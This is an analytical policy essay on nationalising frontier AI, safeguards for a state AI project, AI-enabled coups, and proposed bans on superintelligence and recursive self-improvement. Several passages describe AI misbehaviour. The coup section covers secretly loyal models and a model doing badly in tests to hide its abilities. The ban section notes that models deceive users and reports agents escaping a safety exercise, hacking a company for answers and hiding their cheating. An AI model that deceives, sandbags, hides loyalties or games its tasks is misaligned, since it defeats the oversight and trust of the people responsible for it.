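The best-known proposals for a national project were not mainly about safety. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members of the Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, approved the report. It asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the work a "DX" rating, which gives orders top priority for industrial supplies. The companies would have stayed in private hands, and the recommendation attached no safety conditions to the funding.

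The recommendation also had little evidence behind it. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* notes that "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in the 800-page report, and that the passage reads like an insertion. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* calls the evidence for a race "threadbare". A year later, the Commission's top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. It also asked for a large quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

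Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the idea a fuller defence. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. "No startup can handle superintelligence", he wrote. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he was recommending the project as well as predicting it. He did not generally favour state control, and Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes him calling himself "a big believer in the American private sector".

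Secrecy was a large part of Aschenbrenner's case. He warned that American developers would leak crucial breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within one or two years, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), which also noted that he invests in AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer already, and that a national project would not be easy to secure either.

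A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to the government's own security experts. But it would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought thinks the government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. It admits it has no special expertise in security, and names the issue as one of the reasons its overall view could be wrong.

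The financial case for a national project has weakened since 2024. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of American output, a share equal to roughly $100 billion a year today. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) described a hypothetical crash AGI programme with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, more than private companies could afford. But by 2026 the industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, and a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project would now increase it by only about a tenth. The state's more distinctive contributions would be secrecy, legal priority and the power to pool the companies' chips.

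Levin and Maas also explain why founding such a project could be dangerous in itself. Extra money speeds up research only when the theory is mature enough to leave engineering problems that many teams can tackle at once. No budget in 1932 could have produced an atomic bomb by 1935. Once governments believe that AGI has reached that stage, each can see a decisive advantage within reach, and their willingness to cooperate may collapse suddenly. If the United States announced a project, China would learn that the American government believed this stage had arrived.

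### How rivals might respond

Hendrycks and colleagues think China would probably not wait to see how the project turned out. If it succeeded, the United States could dictate terms, and if the United States lost control of its AI, China would suffer too. Either prospect gives China a reason to interfere. It could start by spying, then secretly tamper with training runs, then openly attack data centres or their power supplies with malware, and use missiles as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

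Many of the best researchers at a single desert site would have to be Chinese nationals, and the site would be easy to watch by satellite. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

This is a serious objection to an open bid for supremacy, but it does not depend much on who owns the laboratory. A private company on the verge of superintelligence would alarm China for the same reasons, and its data centres would be no harder to attack. A national project adds to the danger mainly by declaring the government's intention and putting more of the work in one place. The threat of sabotage also may not keep the peace. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to keep terrorists out while still allowing rival states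 to monitor the work and interfere with it.

Barnett and Scher think that replacing lightly regulated companies with an American national project would cut the risk of misuse from high to low but increase the risks of war and of a lasting bad political order. Their ratings, which rest on judgement rather than measurement, put the risk of losing control as high in both cases, although according to the race argument a merger should reduce it.

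### Would a state project slow innovation, and would that be bad?

Thierer objects to state control on economic grounds. In a competitive market, he argues, many firms try different ideas and customers help decide which survive. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. Under state control, he argues, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians. He cites U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant. He expects state control to make the United States lose ground to other countries, because he credits private experimentation for its lead.

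His evidence comes mostly from airlines, broadcasting and telephones, where regulators protected established firms from competition. It is less relevant to a well-funded attempt to reach a defined technical goal, and the Manhattan and Apollo projects are counterexamples. A state project might be good at scaling up methods that already work but poor at finding new ones.

It is also unclear whether slower innovation would be a drawback of a merger. People who think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe might welcome the bureaucracy that Thierer dreads, but most plans for a national project have come from people who mainly fear China and would not welcome it. Supporters cannot easily promise that such a project will both move faster than the companies would and take more time over safety, unless it first builds a long lead and then uses that lead to slow down.

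Forethought tentatively opposes centralisation, mainly because it thinks the harm from concentrating power in one project would outweigh any benefits. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and accepts that a higher figure could reverse its conclusion. Its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. It expects how well a project is designed to matter more than how many projects there are.

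### Building safeguards into a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a centralised government AI project less dangerous. She does not say whether a government should centralise AI development.

Under the proposed system of information escalation, engineers would report bad news quickly to the people in charge. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. The proposed emergency channel is modelled on CRITIC, the American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president, which in its first year cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who thought a decision was unsafe could challenge it anonymously through a representative.

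Pause protocols would let any technical employee stop a training run immediately, as a worker in a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Longer stops would need approval from increasingly senior people, partly to limit the harm a saboteur could do. Engineers would also have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before and after pre-training, before using the model internally, and before giving it new permissions. A merger has an advantage here because a single project can set one threshold for stopping without losing to a laxer competitor.

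A board of civilian technical experts would judge the safety cases, and a supermajority would have to agree before work continued. Congress would make the board's decisions binding, whereas the Manhattan Project's panel of physicists could only advise. This partly answers Forethought's question about what would stop a powerful project from ignoring its own checks. But Congress could change the law in a crisis, and under the models she suggests, the president would nominate the board's members.

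An audit team and a risk-monitoring team would replace some of the scrutiny that competitors now provide. The first would look for weaknesses in the safety work, and the second would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. American nuclear regulators expect a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once every 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no established way to produce such a figure for AI.

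Her geopolitics division would follow Chinese progress and prepare for crises such as the theft of a model, a threat of war or an attempted coup by the project's staff. She would keep it separate from the engineers, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to work less cautiously. The racing model seems to imply that tracking rivals adds to the danger, because knowing about rivals makes its teams more reckless. But the teams in the model are either ignorant or correct about their rivals, and never falsely believe that one is close behind. Correcting an inflated estimate could reduce the danger, even if complete ignorance would be safer still.

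A verification project would address the race between the United States and China, which a domestic merger would not affect. It would develop ways for each country to check that the other was keeping an agreement to limit AI, including controls built into chips. Hastings-Woodhouse would place the project in a national laboratory outside the secret core of the programme, so that foreign scientists could contribute. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions in 1988, while they were still rivals.

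The last feature is a plan for automated research that would limit how much authority AI systems have over the development of their successors. If these systems made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. The project would therefore cap the speed-up, even if its computers could go faster.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that these rules would delay AGI. Developers could not yet write a convincing safety case for a model far more capable than those of 2025, so a project that obeyed the rules would have to stop until somebody worked out how to write one. A government that had founded the project to beat China would be strongly tempted to relax the rules.

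Most of the safeguards do not require a merger. Congress could order private companies to accept outside audits, protect whistleblowers and present safety cases. It could even impose a common threshold for stopping by adopting an arrangement that Forethought suggests, in which several companies continue to compete but each needs a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

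## Would public control spread power or concentrate it?

Forethought opposes a single project mainly because of the power it would give the people in charge. Supporters of public ownership also worry about concentrated power, but they think a few executives already have too much of it. Both could be right, since nationalisation would weaken the executives and strengthen whoever controlled the government.

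### The democratic case for public ownership

Ackerman, a national-security journalist, makes the bluntest democratic case. In his column of 30 October 2026, he argues that AI threatens people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives, while almost nobody outside the AI companies can see what they are building. He says the public cannot tell whether the companies are making "an extinction machine" or exaggerating the danger to attract investors.

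Ackerman cites a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, under which regulators could block a model if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for using one regulatory power does not make smaller harms legal. But the bill does support his broader complaint that a company is helping to decide how dangerous its own products may be. He also quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. If Hubinger is even roughly right, a few companies are exposing people to an enormous risk they never agreed to. That is a strong argument for democratic control, but voters could exercise that control either by banning AI development or by nationalising it.

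Some readers took the column as a call to bail the companies out, and one told Ackerman how much France had paid owners when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing, calling this "a sovereignty question". His reasoning seems to be that a state does not pay people to give up a weapon of mass destruction, because holding one makes them its rivals.

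Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act to bring AI under public control, but the Act no longer lets the government requisition property, and even if it did, the Constitution would require compensation. The owners are no longer all oligarchs, since anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose a cheaper and more clearly legal route, which is to wait for the companies to fail. Courts normally base compensation on market value, so a collapse would bring the lawful price close to the one Ackerman wants. But Anthropic's record flotation in November suggests that investors do not expect a collapse soon.

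Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Public laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, while the data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners and regulated charges. This would disperse power more than an ordinary takeover, because the people who built the models would not own the machines that ran them. The models would be open and free of advertising. Researchers would receive civil-service pay, which might drive many of them to private or foreign rivals. Schneier and Sanders point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as precedents, but none of those laboratories builds frontier models.

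Some company leaders have also considered public control. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project".

### Public AI alongside private firms

A more moderate proposal would keep the companies private and give them a public competitor. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024), Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the government should build its own data centres, organise its data, train its models and hire the staff to do this. They compare this to a public option in other services, which people can use without losing the private ones.

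Their main argument is that a government dependent on one supplier must accept its prices and terms, and that the supplier's owner may disagree with national policy. They give the example of Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network gave him influence over the war in Ukraine. A government with its own models could do the work itself if private offers were poor. It could also work on problems that companies neglect because they are unprofitable, including some kinds of safety research.

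Sitaraman and Pascal would also regulate private AI companies as public utilities. American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, because a railway that owned a coal company could overcharge competing coal companies or refuse to serve them. A similar rule could keep chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers under separate ownership. Other rules would make each serve all customers on equal terms.

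Public models would spread power only if they were good enough to use instead of private ones. Building models that good would cost far more than the federal government has been willing to spend. One federal programme that Sitaraman and Pascal describe as a promising start had a requested budget of $455 million, less than 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Another, the National AI Research Resource, relied on the dominant companies to contribute computing power.

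Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the government has abused its power too, for example by spying on civil rights leaders, and they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. But they think it would be better if public employees were the first to encounter a superintelligence, partly because the government would keep it in a closed, classified facility. That might stop the system from escaping or a company from releasing it too early, but it would also leave a small group of officials in sole possession of the most powerful technology in the world.

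### How AI could free a leader from needing other people

Even dictators need soldiers who are willing to fire, officials who carry out orders, and workers who keep the economy going. Coups are rare in established democracies partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how advanced AI could remove this check. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI has improved quickly at hacking since the report came out, but no country has replaced its army with robots. The report describes three ways such AI would make a coup easier.

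**Open loyalty to one leader.** Suppose a government that fears war buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The designers train them to follow both the law and the president, but don't specify which comes first if they conflict. When he gives an illegal order, the robots carry it out. He would not need to replace the whole army with robots to stage a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

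The same could happen more slowly in government offices. Officials who think an order is wrong can resign, leak documents or delay carrying it out, but AI systems trained to obey might do none of these things. Governments also leave many of their legal powers largely unused because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce minor laws against political opponents.

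In a secret loyalty scenario, the head of an AI project replaces most of its engineers with obedient AI systems, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the armed forces buy systems that pass every test but will follow his orders when he gives them.

Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, although in 2025 the deception was crude and easy to find. Planting a secret loyalty in a model also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. They become less likely to notice as AI takes over the work, and Claude already writes most of the code at Anthropic.

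A small group that kept the best AI to itself could use a large lead in hacking to take over military robots, or in engineering to build weapons in secret. It could also use AI strategists to win elections, find legal loopholes and remove checks on its power one at a time. Companies and governments already have good reasons to restrict dangerous models, as when they limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Restricting access becomes dangerous when only a handful of people have it and nobody outside the group knows what the AI can do.

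These mechanisms can reinforce one another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the president creates a national AI project and appoints a director with very broad authority. The director replaces his researchers with AI systems loyal to him, which plant secret loyalties in the country's military robots. He uses the robots against the president. So state ownership would not guarantee that elected leaders controlled the project.

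Forethought calls the risk of such a coup "alarmingly high" but gives no probability. Its scenarios show how a coup might work, but they are much weaker evidence that one is likely. Forethought also believes safeguards could make the risk very low if work on them starts early.

### Would private ownership be safer?

All these dangers also exist when private companies develop AI. The table shows how a state monopoly would change them.

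| Route to power | With several private developers | With a state monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | A president could demand it from a supplier, which might refuse | No independent supplier could refuse |
| AI secretly loyal to someone | A chief executive could plant the loyalty, but rivals might detect it | The director or an official could plant it, with no equally skilled outsider to check |
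| Hacking of military robots | A company with a large lead could attempt it | A few officials could have that lead, and one flaw might affect every robot |
| Secret production of weapons | A dominant company could convert its factories | Officials could hide the work behind military secrecy |
| Gradual removal of checks | A president could buy AI advice, but so could opponents | A president could have much better advice than opponents |

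The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a small practical test of the first row. The two uses Anthropic refused to allow, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, could both help in a coup, and the government could not make the company agree. A state-owned developer could not have refused. Still, the protection was limited, because it depended on one company's principles and the Pentagon was free to look for a more willing supplier.

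Forethought thinks the greatest risk of secretly loyal AI models comes from the leaders of AI projects, and a chief executive who controls a private company might face less scrutiny than a public official. A state takeover could reduce that risk if it put independent inspectors inside the laboratory, but closing the competing laboratories that could have tested the models would increase it.

Competition may not last. Forethought notes that frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one large firm can supply customers more cheaply than several small ones. Models are very expensive to develop but cheap to copy and sell. If AI began to automate AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. In August 2026 Schneier and Sanders judged open and Chinese models to be only a few months behind the leaders, so no company had a secure monopoly.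 If one did emerge, the choice would be between a private monopoly and a public one, and the case for state control would be much stronger.

More developers also mean more people who could misuse the technology. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post from 2025, points out that someone with an extreme ideology might order an AI to seize power before anyone else could. Government control would leave fewer people able to give that order, but the same post warns that it could put the technology in "dangerous human hands". Whether this would be an improvement depends on how much one trusts the few people who would keep access, including future leaders.

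### Owner, customer and regulator

Suppose the government owns the leading AI company, and tests show that its newest model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The regulator should delay the release, but the treasury would lose income during the delay, and the armed forces want the model before China has a better one. If all three answer to the same president, he may press the regulator to allow the release.

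Michael Bloomberg, the media company founder and former mayor of New York, makes a similar objection to public stakes in AI companies. *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his view that the government would become an investor with a reason to seek profit, which would encourage cronyism. He would rather change the tax code if the companies contribute too little to the public.

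The government would still have an interest in AI profits if it taxed AI companies instead of owning them. The federal government already takes 21% of taxable corporate profits, far more than it would earn from the 5% stake that OpenAI suggested. But a tax falls on the whole industry, so it gives the government little reason to care which company wins, whereas owning one company gives it a reason to protect that company from competitors. Heavy dependence on AI revenue could be dangerous under either arrangement. Forethought compares it with the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable because they need less from their taxpayers.

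Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute cites reports by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that state-owned companies suffer from "politically motivated ownership interference" and can become channels for patronage. He is especially worried about AI because it produces speech, and officials who own a developer could influence what its models tell people about elections or wars. Thierer also mentions Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage. Carr's threats show that a regulator can pressure the media without owning any of it. Ownership would give officials a less visible way to apply pressure, because they could appoint the people who train the models.

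David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warns of a "central government AI" that could rewrite history and enforce political conformity. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) contrasts this with Senator Sanders's claim that public ownership would let the government block decisions that harm Americans. Both men are describing the same power used by different people, since a board majority that can stop a company from helping with mass surveillance can also order it to help.

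Separating the government's roles as shareholder and regulator would reduce the conflict between them. An independent fund could hold non-voting shares, while a regulator outside the president's control decided which models were safe. But the public would then gain income without control, which would not satisfy people who want public ownership mainly to restrain the executives.

### What safeguards could stop, and what could defeat them

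A state monopoly would have to replace competition with rules. Forethought warns that such rules would be easier to reverse than competition, because they would be a policy choice, whereas companies must compete to survive. It therefore prefers partnerships with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to any model that a central project trained.

*Divided control* is meant to prevent one person from commanding a robot army. Separate officers could each command a small group of robots, so a general would need human subordinates to move a large force, or any large operation could require approval from several people. The armed forces would buy robots from several suppliers, and each robot would have an off-switch that did not depend on AI. A leader could defeat these measures by appointing allies to the key posts. Using several suppliers would also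 offer little protection if they all designed their robots with the same project's AI, which would be hard to avoid under a state monopoly.

Control could be similarly divided inside the laboratory. Different teams could control different stages of development, and several bodies could keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model. The fingerprint would help them detect later tampering, but not a loyalty planted during training.

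If developers published the rules they trained a model to follow, often called a model specification, outsiders could see how it was meant to behave. The rules could require it to obey the law, refuse partisan work, and report anyone who asked for help with a coup. This would make it hard to introduce a model openly loyal to a leader without a public argument. Publication would offer less protection against a leader with access to an unrestricted version, or against hidden training that contradicted the rules. To detect hidden training, auditors would need to examine the model's internal workings, training data and code as well as its answers. Even without hidden training, the rules might not settle what the model should do in a constitutional crisis, when each side claimed that the law supported it.

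*Legislative oversight* could expose secret projects and partisan uses of AI. Forethought proposes giving information to members of all major parties, along with access to advanced AI to help them understand it. The legislature could then cut off funding or change the law. Oversight would fail if the president's party controlled Congress and chose not to investigate, or if a secretly loyal model did badly in tests to hide its abilities. A profitable state company would also need less money from Congress, which would weaken the threat to withhold it.

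*Courts* could declare an order unlawful, as the Supreme Court did when Truman seized the steel mills. But they rely on other people to enforce their judgments. Truman obeyed the ruling, but a president with loyal robots might not. Forethought suggests building a judicial veto into the command of military AI, which would work only if the designers made it impossible to bypass. Courts are also slow, as Anthropic's unfinished litigation against the Pentagon shows.

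*Multinational ownership* would give foreign governments a say. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint monopoly on AGI, partly to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Its model is Intelsat, an international organisation founded to establish and own a global satellite network (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). The United States would run the AI project day to day and hold 52% of the votes, while its partners would have "meaningful influence" over a small number of decisions.

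Such a veto could stop an American president from using the project however he liked, provided he respected the agreement. He could break it by sending troops to data centres on American soil. Placing some of the hardware abroad, or splitting control of the model weights, would make this harder. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States and Britain agreed in 1943 to share nuclear research and to seek each other's consent before using the bomb, but Congress ended most of the sharing in 1946.

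A determined leader with enough support could probably dismantle any of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many would-be autocrats would act only if they had an easy chance. It also thinks that powerful people have a reason to agree on safeguards now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. That is a good argument for setting the rules before a project exists, because the project's leaders would have much more to lose from them afterwards.

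### Three meanings of "public"

People who call for public AI may want the state to own it, voters to control it, or citizens to benefit from it. State ownership doesn't guarantee voter control or public benefit. For example, the state could own a secret laboratory without voters or most members of Congress knowing anything about its work.

Voters can hold the people who control AI to account if they can find out how it is being used and remove those responsible, which does not require state ownership. A private company that must publish its test results, accept inspectors and serve all customers equally may be more accountable than a classified government project. Elections happen only every few years, so voters would also need other institutions to protect them from a leader who used AI to make the next election unfair.

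Even a public share of AI's financial benefits far larger than OpenAI's proposed 5% stake might leave citizens without power. That stake was worth about $42.6 billion in July 2026, or roughly $125 for each American. Techdirt asked how the public would receive the money and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a future in which the first project to build AGI can decide what happens to everyone else. The project might choose to share its power, but people who depended on that choice would have no way to object if it later changed course.

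## What would the proposed bans forbid, and could they be enforced?

A ban on superintelligence would end the argument over who should control it by forbidding anyone to build it. The ban would work only if courts could tell which systems the law covered and inspectors could find anyone who built one anyway. The American proposals of 2025 and 2026 define what they forbid in very different ways. The most detailed enforcement plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would limit chips, training runs and research.

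### Four proposals compared

| Proposal | What it would forbid | For how long | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar, September 2026) | Developing or deploying superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | Permanently for superintelligence; until new rules exist for the rest | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
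| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna, September 2026) | Models that improve themselves or change their own goals or shutdown controls | Until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves | A new licensing agency | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system |
| Recommendations to California (November 2026) | Nothing outright, but the state could cap RSI and order emergency shutdowns | As long as the state chose | The state | Left to later legislation |

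The Statement is a petition and sets out no means of enforcement. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public clearly supports building it. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon from the American right, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Stuart Russell, another signatory, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

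The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, released a poll of Americans with it. 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The poll does not support the conclusion of the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because those outside the 5% include people who want safety tests or have no opinion. The 64% is better evidence of public support for a ban, though the poll comes from an organisation that was campaigning for one.

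Sanders and Casar's bill goes furthest. Besides the permanent ban, it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetical operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. The Senate could therefore prolong the pause for years, without voting to extend it, by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

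The ban also may not bind the government. According to the sponsors' summary, it forbids any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government. Unless the bill defines these terms to include the government, a national laboratory might argue that it was exempt.

Khanna's plan is closer to licensing than prohibition, because his agency could eventually approve the self-improvement that the law banned. Stan describes independent auditors who would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, and deploying one that destroyed civilian populations would become a crime against humanity.

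None of these proposals is law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) said the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Democrats won both houses in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. But unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs, and President Trump could veto any that passed. Some safety campaigners also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

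### Would the ban cover today's models?

Sanders and Casar changed their definition in September. Their summary of 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Stan, the bill they introduced on 23 September covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

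Suppose evaluators test a model on 100 kinds of intellectual work. It does better than an average adult on 80 of them, better than a typical professional on 45, and better than anyone alive on 20. The wording of 3 September would cover this model, because even the 45 kinds of work on which it beats professionals are a broad range. Under the later wording, the answer depends on whether "human" means the average adult, whom the model beats at most tasks, or the typical professional, whom it does not. The Statement's ban would not cover the model, because its organisers define superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, and this model does so on only 20. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, defines it as AI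 that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a definition the model is even further from meeting.

Real frontier models are similarly uneven. They match skilled professionals in programming, mathematics and finding security flaws, but people still choose most of the research goals at Anthropic. A leading model of late 2026 very probably meets the "match or exceed" test. Whether it meets the later test would depend on which comparison a court chose and how it counted "domains", since a domain could be as narrow as chess or as broad as running a company.

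A second list in the bill is more problematic. Casar told reporters that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions (Roll Call). Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because a ban could cover current models, which already deceive people. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that these models lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders promoted the bill by citing an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers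 to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

If deception alone triggered the ban, the ban would cover products that people use every day. This is the main complaint in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason. The consequences would be severe, because the bill forbids deployment as well as development and requires the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Casar presumably does not intend this result, since he says that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from AI.

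Supporters could reply that a vague definition is better than one that could miss a dangerous system, and that the department would fill in the details. That is reasonable for a licensing rule, but harder to accept for a crime that carries 20 years in prison, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person could not tell what it forbids. The pause avoids this problem by setting a numerical limit, but the limit is low. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so the pause would stop companies from training a new model on the scale of one from 2023, whatever its purpose.

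### Where does AI-assisted programming become self-improvement?

Khanna and the Californian officials mostly avoid the word "superintelligence" and focus on how companies build AI. California's proposed power to cap RSI applies to AI that "can design its own successor without human input", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The condition "without human input" excludes nearly everything companies do now.

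An AI company might use a model in any of these ways:

- An engineer asks it to write a piece of code, then checks the result.
- An engineer describes an experiment, and the model writes the code, runs it and reports back.
- The model chooses and runs the experiments, and a manager reads a weekly summary.
- The model designs and trains its successor, and people learn about it afterwards.

California's definition clearly covers only the last case. A company could avoid the definition by paying a manager to approve every proposal, even if the manager didn't understand them. But a definition broad enough to cover the experiment in the second case would also cover much of the ordinary work at Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code. The danger increases gradually from one case to the next as people understand less of what the model is doing, and no obvious event marks the start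 of RSI.

Khanna's wording on models that alter their own containment or shutdown controls is easier to apply, because such a change is a definite act that a log could record. His ban on models that "recursively self-improve" has the same unclear boundary as California's.

California legislators have since tried to avoid the problem by limiting computing power. On 7 December Senator Josh Becker and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27 (White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories could devote to RSI, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) adds that the bill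 includes minimum spending on safety and security, a delay before a company can use a new model for AI research, and possibly absolute limits on how fast capabilities may advance. A separate bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the package's moratorium on self-improving AI as temporary.

A cap on the share of compute used for RSI becomes weaker as a company's total compute grows. If a company may use 20% of its compute for RSI and its total triples in a year, as OpenAI's planned spending on compute did in 2026, the permitted amount also triples. The state would have to cut the share below 7% to keep that amount from growing. This is presumably why the caps would change so often. Officials would also have to agree with the companies on what counts as research, since the same chips can serve customers in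 the morning and run experiments in the afternoon.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He accepts that risk now because he thinks RSI could be less than a year away. Federal law might stop the state first. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

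### How a treaty would enforce a halt

Scher and colleagues base their plan on hardware, because inspectors can find and count specialised chips more easily than software or ideas. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The coalition would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and runs below 10²² would be unrestricted.

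The treaty's upper limit is one-tenth of the limit in the Sanders-Casar pause. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for its gpt-oss-120B model. The American pause would allow new training runs of that size, but the treaty would forbid them. People could still use existing models.

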